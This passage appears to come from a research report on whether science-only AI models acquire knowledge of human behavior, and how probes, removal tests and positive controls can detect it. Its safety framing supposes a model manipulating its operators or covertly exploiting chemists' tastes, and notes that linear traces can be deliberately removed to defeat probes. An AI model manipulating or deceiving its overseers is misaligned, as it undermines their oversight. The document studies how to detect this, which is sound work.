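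Luo, Sun and Love plan to add psychology papers to the training data and see how the scores change. Removing papers would be more informative for a developer of science-only models. If removing the behavioral journals lowered accuracy much more on human behavior than on cells and molecules, those journals would be an important source of the model's knowledge about people. If accuracy on human behavior barely fell, either the other papers would contain much of the same information or the test would not depend on it.

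Researchers can also test a model's predictions of human behavior directly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. GPT-4's success is unsurprising, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing. The same questions would test a science-only text model much better than BrainBench does, because the answers concern how people respond to one another.

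### Stereotypes in a model trained on science

Researchers have used CrowS-Pairs, a label-free test, to look for social attitudes in Galactica. It contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, and one sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) gives the example "people who live in trailers are alcoholics". A model with no preference would give the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability in half of the pairs.

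*Galactica* (2022) reports a score of 60.5% for its largest version, with 120 billion weights. The two general models in the comparison, GPT-3 and OPT, scored higher, but 60.5% is still far too high to be chance with so many pairs. The paper attributes the lower score to the scientific corpus, which probably contains fewer stereotypes than the online discussions in OPT's training data.

Training on science therefore seems to have reduced this trace of human attitudes without removing it. The remaining preference for stereotypical sentences may arise because scientific papers discuss stereotypes, or because they report real associations, such as the one between poverty and drinking. In some pairs, the stereotypical sentence may contain more common words. Only some of these explanations involve knowledge of what people believe about one another.

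### The same papers backward

A correct choice between two texts doesn't show that a model processes them as people do. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained three sizes of GPT-2 on the neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order, so that "brain" became "niarb". They also reversed the BrainBench abstracts. These models did slightly better than the ones trained on normal text, although the difference was not statistically significant. The largest model trained on reversed text surpassed the human experts.

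The result is less strange than it sounds, because the probability of a whole text doesn't depend on the direction in which one calculates it. For two words a and b,

p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b | a) = p(b) × p(a | b)

A perfect model would therefore give a text the same total probability in either direction. The real models had consistently higher perplexity on the reversed text, but the difference between the two versions of an abstract was still informative.

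Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that language models are general pattern learners, and that success on language tasks is poor evidence of human-like processing. But a model doesn't have to think like a person to predict human behavior, and their experiment doesn't show that the models lack information about people. Reversing the text of a paper on risk aversion preserves all its findings, and a model could learn them in that form.

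The abstracts that were difficult for the models also tended to differ from those that were difficult for the experts. Across the 200 cases, difficulty for the experts correlated at only 0.13 with difficulty for the models trained on normal text, and at 0.05 with difficulty for the models trained on reversed text. Between models, difficulty correlated at 0.69 on average. Each abstract had only about five human answers, which makes the human measure noisy and lowers its correlation with the models' results. Even so, the models probably don't get their answers by imitating how experts judge abstracts.

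### Word vectors that anticipated later research

Papers that never mention people can still help predict what scientists will do. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network called Word2vec on about 3.3 million abstracts, mostly about materials. It learned a vector of 200 numbers for each word by predicting which words occur nearby. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur together.

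To compare two vectors a and b, the researchers used cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity. Suppose the vector for the word "thermoelectric" is (3, 4), and two compounds have the vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3). The first compound's similarity to the word is 24/25 = 0.96 and the second's is 0, so the first is the better candidate.

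Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked compounds that had not yet appeared in an abstract with thermoelectric terms. One of their top candidates, CsAgGa₂Se₄, appeared near words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which also appeared near "thermoelectric". The vectors linked the compound to the application through these shared contexts.

The researchers then repeated the ranking for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only the abstracts available before that year. On average, the top 50 compounds were eight times as likely as a random unstudied compound to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as a random compound with a nonzero band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics have. The top five based on abstracts from before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, one of the best thermoelectrics now known, which researchers first reported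 in 2012.

This historical test counts a prediction as correct if a later abstract mentions the compound with a thermoelectric term, so it measures what scientists went on to study. A separate test suggests that the vectors also captured some physics. Among candidates with available calculations, the top ten had an average computed power factor (a measure of thermoelectric performance) of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. Berkeley Lab, where the researchers worked, presented the method as a way to find materials that people should study but haven't yet.

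### Forecasting the scientists

A compound can appear in the literature as a thermoelectric only if somebody decides to study it. Its chance of appearing is therefore

P(reported) = P(studied) × P(reported if studied)

Suppose one compound has a 50% chance of working well enough to report but only a 2% chance of being studied, while a second has a 25% chance of working and a 20% chance of being studied. The first is the better material to try, but the second is five times as likely to be published (5% versus 1%). A forecaster who only wants to predict publications should choose the second, and to do so has to predict which compounds people will study.

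Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, modeled that attention directly. They built a network that connects each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties in its title or abstract. Their program takes random walks through the network, starting from a property such as thermoelectricity. It picks a random paper that mentions the property, picks an author or a material from that paper, and moves to another paper with the same author or material. The researchers then removed the authors' names from the walks and trained word vectors on what remained, treating each walk as a sentence. A material's vector ends up close to a property's if the walks often connect the two, including through scientists who have worked on both.

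In forecasts made from papers published before 2001 for three properties of energy materials, this method was about twice as precise as the vectors that Tshitoyan and colleagues used. Modeling scientists explains only part of the gain, because walks that ignored authors also did substantially better than the older vectors, perhaps because they left out vague words that were irrelevant to discovery. The comparison for existing drugs that might treat other diseases better isolates the effect of modeling scientists. Including the distribution of experts made those forecasts 43% more precise than forecasts from otherwise identical models that used research content alone.

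The largest difference was for COVID-19. Of the treatments that the two versions of the method ranked highest at the start of 2020, 36% and 38% entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the older method. Sourati and Evans call this an improvement of 350% to 400%, but 38% is 3.8 times 10%, an improvement of 280%.

The method also predicted who would make the discoveries. On average, 40% of the 50 scientists it ranked highest each year published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material the following year. For solar-cell materials, the figure was 20%. Scientists tend to keep working in the same field, so a list of the field's most active authors might also do well.

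Sourati and Evans found stronger evidence that publication depends on human attention by varying how much their method favored materials close to the scientists who study a property. The setting runs from −1, which favors materials close to those scientists, to 1, which favors materials far from them. At 0, only scientific plausibility counts. As they raised the setting above 0, the share of predictions that scientists later published dropped sharply, but the average quality of the materials, according to physical theory or data on protein interactions, did not collapse until about 0.4. Many promising materials therefore seem to remain unstudied because few people are in a position to think of them.

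A forecast of what scientists will publish is thus partly a forecast of human behavior, which fits Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about leaks. Deleting author names from a science-only model's training data would probably remove some of the information about scientists' behavior. It would not remove all of it, since Tshitoyan and colleagues' vectors anticipated scientists' choices from abstracts alone.

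It is less clear how much psychology this involves. Sourati and Evans relate their results to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge something as more common if it comes to mind easily. In their account, scientists are more likely to consider a combination of ideas that they often encounter in papers and conversations. Scientists may also stay close to familiar materials because they have the right equipment and skills. Either way, knowing which compound a field will study next would do little to help a system manipulate its operators.

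### Right answers without psychology, and knowledge without right answers

A label-free test rules out the possibility that a probe learned the answer, but it doesn't show what kind of knowledge produced it. A model trained on economics papers might give "most participants chose the certain $50" a high probability because similar sentences are common in those papers. It might lack any general representation of risk aversion and fail when the same choice appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a decision between two job offers. Researchers can check this by testing the model on situations that differ from those in its training data.

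Text statistics alone may still be enough to create a safety risk. If they let a model predict people accurately in many new situations, a system could use those predictions to influence people, so the important question is how widely the predictions hold.

A low score is harder to interpret, because a model may hold information that its outputs don't show. In Lippert and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at only 0.07. But GPT-3.5 was trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it probably had relevant information about people and failed to turn it into numerical forecasts.

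Additional training can also lower scores. In the BrainBench study, models tuned for conversation or following instructions did about 3 points worse than the original versions, although the tuning probably didn't erase much of their knowledge of neuroscience. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues warn that asking a model questions in words can give less reliable results than reading its probabilities or training a classifier on its activations. A developer who wants to rule out knowledge about people would therefore still need probes, even though probes tend to learn from their training labels.

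## Whether the model uses the information, and what a failed probe shows

A probe that passes every control described so far shows that training made some fact about people easier to extract from a model's activations, but that fact may still have no effect on what the model does. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be in a layer the researchers didn't examine or in a form their probe couldn't read.

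### Information a model doesn't need

Networks often keep information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

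Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a model of the same design from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and in artificial tasks the models even encoded features that were pure noise for the task.

A model can also fail to use information it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one. The paper concludes that the answer was present but not used. However, the probe learned from correct answers, so it may have done part of the task itself.

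### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a more direct test of use: remove the information and check whether the model gets worse at its own task. They applied it to BERT, whose task is to predict words. To remove a direction w (a list of numbers with length 1) from the activations h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

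If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and nothing that reads only the first number can tell two inputs apart any more. The full test goes as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech. If it can't beat the most common answer, stop.
2. Remove the directions the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until no linear probe beats the most common answer.
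4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it does its task.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and measure again, since any removal can do damage.
6. Give the correct labels back to the altered network and retrain its final step. If performance doesn't recover, the removal took away more than the property.

With the words visible in its input, BERT originally predicted about 94% of them correctly. After removal from the last layer, the results included, in percent:

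| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt its predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. The result also depends on the task. When they masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one point. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT relied on the property.

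The repeated removals can destroy too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They needed 779 removals to erase the grammatical role of each word, although BERT's activations have only 768 entries. Word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but the same number of random removals lowered it to 4.7%. Random removals did more damage for two of the three properties, so the experiment gives no evidence that BERT used those two.

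Two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, did better. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property. After mean projection of grammatical roles, BERT still predicted 79.5% of words, compared with 94.0% after random removals, so BERT uses grammatical roles, but far less than the original method suggested.

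Other researchers remove too little, often deleting only the single direction that one probe found. *Refit the Probe* trained a fresh probe after this deletion, and in every case it checked, the fresh probe was about as accurate as the original. Suppose a layer holds the same number y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves the second. The network's performance then collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, so the result doesn't show whether the network needs y. When the paper removed everything a linear probe could find, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while random removals of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

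*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines the two kinds of error in one score. Completeness C measures how fully an intervention removes the property, and selectivity S, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how well it preserves everything else:

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention with C = 0.9 and S = 0.3 scores 0.45. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but scores 0 because it removes nothing.

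Researchers can also change parts of the activations instead of deleting them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Changing some features changed only the probe's prediction, while changing others also changed the model's behavior. A probe's weights alone did not show which features affected behavior.

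### Probes that respond to something else

A removal test assumes that the probe found the right property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* shows that a probe can easily find a mixture of that property and another one. Suppose a probe should score restaurant reviews by the quality of the service, T, but its score is T + 0.5 × N, where N is the quality of the food and both are 1 for good and 0 for bad. Reviews with good service score 1 or 1.5, and those with bad service score 0 or 0.5. The probe ranks every review with good service above every review with bad service, so its accuracy doesn't reveal that it also responds to the food.

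The paper trained many linear probes on reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. It then tested them on reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food. Among probes for one model whose accuracy did not differ significantly, the edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. In short biographies, changing a person's gender moved the score for surgeon versus nurse by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two jobs.

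The cause was mostly the probes' training data. Training probes on data without the correlation nearly eliminated the systematic shift in three of the four settings and reduced it in the restaurant reviews. If researchers can't get such data, they can choose among probes by their accuracy on cases where the two properties don't match. This made the chosen probe less sensitive wherever the usual choice had a problem, and lowered accuracy by about one point at most.

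Expected value is the obvious nuisance variable when a probe predicts people's choices between gambles. Researchers can't edit it without also changing what people choose, but they could look for pairs of problems in which people chose gamble B equally often even though its advantage in expected value differed. If the probe's score differs between the two problems, the probe responds to expected value beyond the effect that expected value has on people's choices.

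In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) handle correlated properties with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the activations from a set of known properties. They measure how much worse the prediction gets when they leave one property out. For gambles, the properties could be the payoffs, the probabilities, their products and the share of people choosing B. If leaving out that share makes no difference, the activations don't reflect human choices beyond what the other properties explain. Like an ordinary probe, this method can't show that the model uses a property, because it leaves the model unchanged.

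### Use in a model that writes equations or molecules

A removal test needs a task at which the model can get worse. For the arithmetic model, that could be solving equations. The following tests are suggestions that nobody appears to have run.

If researchers removed everything that predicts human choices from the arithmetic model, they would also remove expected value, and its arithmetic would probably fail. That would show only that the model needs expected value to do arithmetic. A better test would remove the directions that predict the part of people's choices that expected value doesn't explain, then compare the damage with that from removing random directions.

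If the model's arithmetic doesn't get worse after the removal, the information is a by-product, at least in that layer and for that task. If it does get worse, the model may be using human preferences, but it is much more likely to be using an ordinary quantity that also predicts them, such as a gamble's probability of paying out. Step 6 of the test can help distinguish these two explanations. If giving the model the human choice shares doesn't restore its arithmetic, the removal took away something other than human preferences.

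For a network that designs molecules, the property could be how much chemists like a molecule. Researchers would remove this information from the network and have chemists rate the new designs. They would also need to check whether the designs had become worse drugs, since chemists may like molecules that make good drugs, which the network was built to produce. If the designs became less appealing without becoming worse drugs, the network would have been using chemists' tastes to make its designs attractive. This is the danger in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, and it can arise even if a system never writes to anyone.

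### Whether use or presence matters for safety

Hubinger's transparency tools would mainly have to rule out that the model currently uses the information. This focus makes sense because a model can't deceive anyone with information that never affects its outputs. Testing for presence is also less informative, since any model that preserves its input would pass. And if developers later train the model on human data, it could learn about people from those data anyway, just as a probe learns from its labels.

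Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about small design changes is a reason to test whether the information is present rather than whether the model uses it, because a removal test covers only the tasks researchers thought to include, and the model may use the information in others. Privacy is a simpler case. Shen and colleagues identified the speaker from the activations of wav2vec2, a speech model, with 94.5% accuracy. Anyone with access to the activations could do the same, whether or not the model uses the speaker's identity.

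Some evidence also suggests that later training favors information that is already easy to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict how much a feature would influence a model's decisions after further training. They based this on how easy the feature was to extract beforehand and how much evidence the new training data gave for it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers trained new classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. When both features strongly predicted the right answer, the classifiers relied strongly on the easy one.

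Training may also weaken information that a model doesn't use. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that training suppressed such features, sometimes even when they predicted the answer perfectly. Many remained partly decodable, though, so developers can't count on training to erase them.

The right standard depends on what will happen to the model. If its weights stay fixed and it only solves equations, its current use of the information matters most. If someone may train it further or let it work with people, the presence of the information also matters, because it could help the model learn to predict people faster. Researchers could measure this by training copies of the science-only model and a suitable control on the same small set of human choices, then comparing how quickly they learn to predict people. If the science-only model learned faster, that would show that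 its earlier training is useful for predicting people, although the advantage could come from arithmetic rather than psychology.

### Why a probe can miss information

A probe for human behavior can fail for several reasons even if the model has learned about people:

- It reads the wrong layer, or the activations at the wrong token.
- The information is in a nonlinear form. In the brain-scan experiments, BrainLM's decoder could use information in the activations that simple regressions couldn't find.
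- There are too few labels for the probe to learn the pattern.
- The researchers chose a behavior that hides what the model has learned. If half of all people avoid risk and the other half seek it equally strongly, the share choosing B may be close to 50% in every problem, which leaves a probe nothing to predict.
- Someone removed the linear traces on purpose. *Excess Separability* warns that a developer can do this without much effect on the model's behavior.

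*Before the Choice* ran into several of these problems. Its researcher had Gemma-4-31B, a language model, choose between two branches of a small map of states, where only one branch led to the better reward. The model chose correctly in 48 of 60 problems of the kind used for the main test. A probe then had to identify a particular state on the branch the model had not chosen.

On 293 pairs of related problems, the probe was right about both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, slightly less than the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used only seven simple features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. The paper nevertheless warns against concluding from this failure that the model had no representation of the other branch.

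Follow-up tests justified the warning. The probe, which matched activations against representations of the state labels taken out of context, couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt directly linked to an action. Simple linear probes, by contrast, could read the model's choice from the activations with 97% to 100% accuracy. A redesigned probe, which used the labels in context, was right about both members of a pair 69% of the time. But there were only two candidates at that depth, so a probe could succeed by finding the state on the chosen branch and picking the other one. A control that did this scored 82%.

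### Making a null result informative

The third version of the experiment included a positive control, a test in which the information is known to be present. The researcher would draw a conclusion about the unchosen branch only if the probe could identify the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, with at least 80% accuracy. The probe's accuracy was 39.9%, so the researcher declared the null result for the unchosen branch inconclusive.

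Much of the problem was the choice of layer. At layer 40 instead of layer 56, the same control reached 75.2%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of training problems, rising from 39.4% with about 218 to 62.1% with 421 and 75.2% with 852. After adding more data, the researcher got 88.6% on new problems.

The improved probe picked the correct continuation out of two 75.6% of the time on the chosen branch and 52.1% of the time (interval 48.0% to 55.7%) on the unchosen branch. Guessing would give 50%. This null result is much more informative than the original one because the probe could detect similar information on the chosen branch. It still applies only to this kind of probe, and the control may have been easier than the real target.

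A null result also means little unless the test has enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. The researcher considered a final test with about 600 new groups of problems but decided not to run it. If the true advantage was two points, the test's estimated power was only 0.35, and researchers usually aim for 0.8.

To compare two probes on the same yes-or-no problems, McNemar's test uses only the cases where exactly one of them is right:

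χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of problems that only the first probe gets right, and b is the number that only the second gets right. Suppose only the probe on a trained model is right on 12% of problems, and only the probe on an untrained copy is right on 8%. Detecting this four-point difference with a power of 0.8 at the usual 5% threshold takes about 980 held-out problems. With 270 problems, as in cpc18, the power is about 0.31, so the test would probably miss the difference.

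Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest running a small pilot to estimate how much data a comparison needs. Their formula for the amount of training data is unreliable because it vastly undercounts the possible probes. It multiplies the number of values a weight can take by the number of weights, when it should raise the first number to the power of the second. To check statistical power, they repeatedly draw samples from the test results and count how often the difference is significant. This method doesn't depend on the formula.

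Trying several probes and layers makes a null result more convincing, because a nonlinear probe at one layer may detect information that a linear probe at another misses. But each extra attempt raises the chance of at least one false positive, which reaches 64% for 20 independent attempts at the 5% threshold. The final version of *Before the Choice* avoided this problem by using the positive control, on separate data, to choose the layer before looking at the unchosen branch.

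### Companion models with known doses

The ideal positive control for a science-only model would be a nearly identical model that has learned a known amount about people. Researchers could train several such models, each with a different amount of human-behavior data, and find the smallest amount that their probe detects. No published study appears to have done this for human behavior.

The closest precedent, *Excess Separability*, concerns test questions that leak into a language model's training data. It proposes training models on the same questions 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times. The detection floor would be the smallest number of repetitions that the probe detects with a power of 0.8. The paper leaves this experiment to future work, but it does test the probe on existing models that other researchers had trained on questions from a known benchmark, repeated 7 or 50 times.

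The probe found no reliable difference between these questions and others that the researchers had randomly held back. One of four tests initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it was at the lower dose, and p rose to 0.0745 once the researchers accounted for uncertainty in their baseline. They say the model with 50 repetitions had demonstrably memorized the questions. Without models whose exposure was known, the same null result could have been mistaken for evidence of no leak.

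For the arithmetic model, a dose could consist of gambles, each followed by a symbol for the option most people chose, mixed in among the ordinary equations. The probe's labels would have to come from different gambles. Researchers should test whether each companion model has learned from its dose by checking that it gives the right symbol for new gambles. If it does and the probe finds nothing, the probe has missed information that the model learned.

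The ordinary probe score would be a poor measure here. On choices13k, the probe on the model without human data already comes within five points of a neural network trained directly on the problem features, so even a large dose of human data might raise the score by only a few points. A more sensitive measure would be how many labels the probe needs, or how much better it predicts people than invented agents.

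Suppose researchers train 20 companions at each dose and count a companion as detected if it scores higher than all of 20 other models trained without human data. With made-up results:

| Human choices in the training data | Companions detected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 |

The smallest dose tested that the probe detects at least 80% of the time is 100,000 choices. If the probe finds nothing in the audited model, that model probably contains less of this information than a typical companion model trained on 100,000 choices, but it could easily contain as much as one trained on 1,000.

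The comparison holds only if the audited model would have learned about people in a similar way. Labeled choices are a very direct dose of this information, while a real leak is more likely to come from the frequencies of numbers or from a paper about risk aversion. *Excess Separability* plans to vary the form of its doses for a similar reason, using exact copies, paraphrases and source documents. It also predicts that a detection floor measured on a small model won't apply to a much larger one, so the companions would have to be about as large as the audited model. For a large model, training them would cost many times as much as training the model itself.
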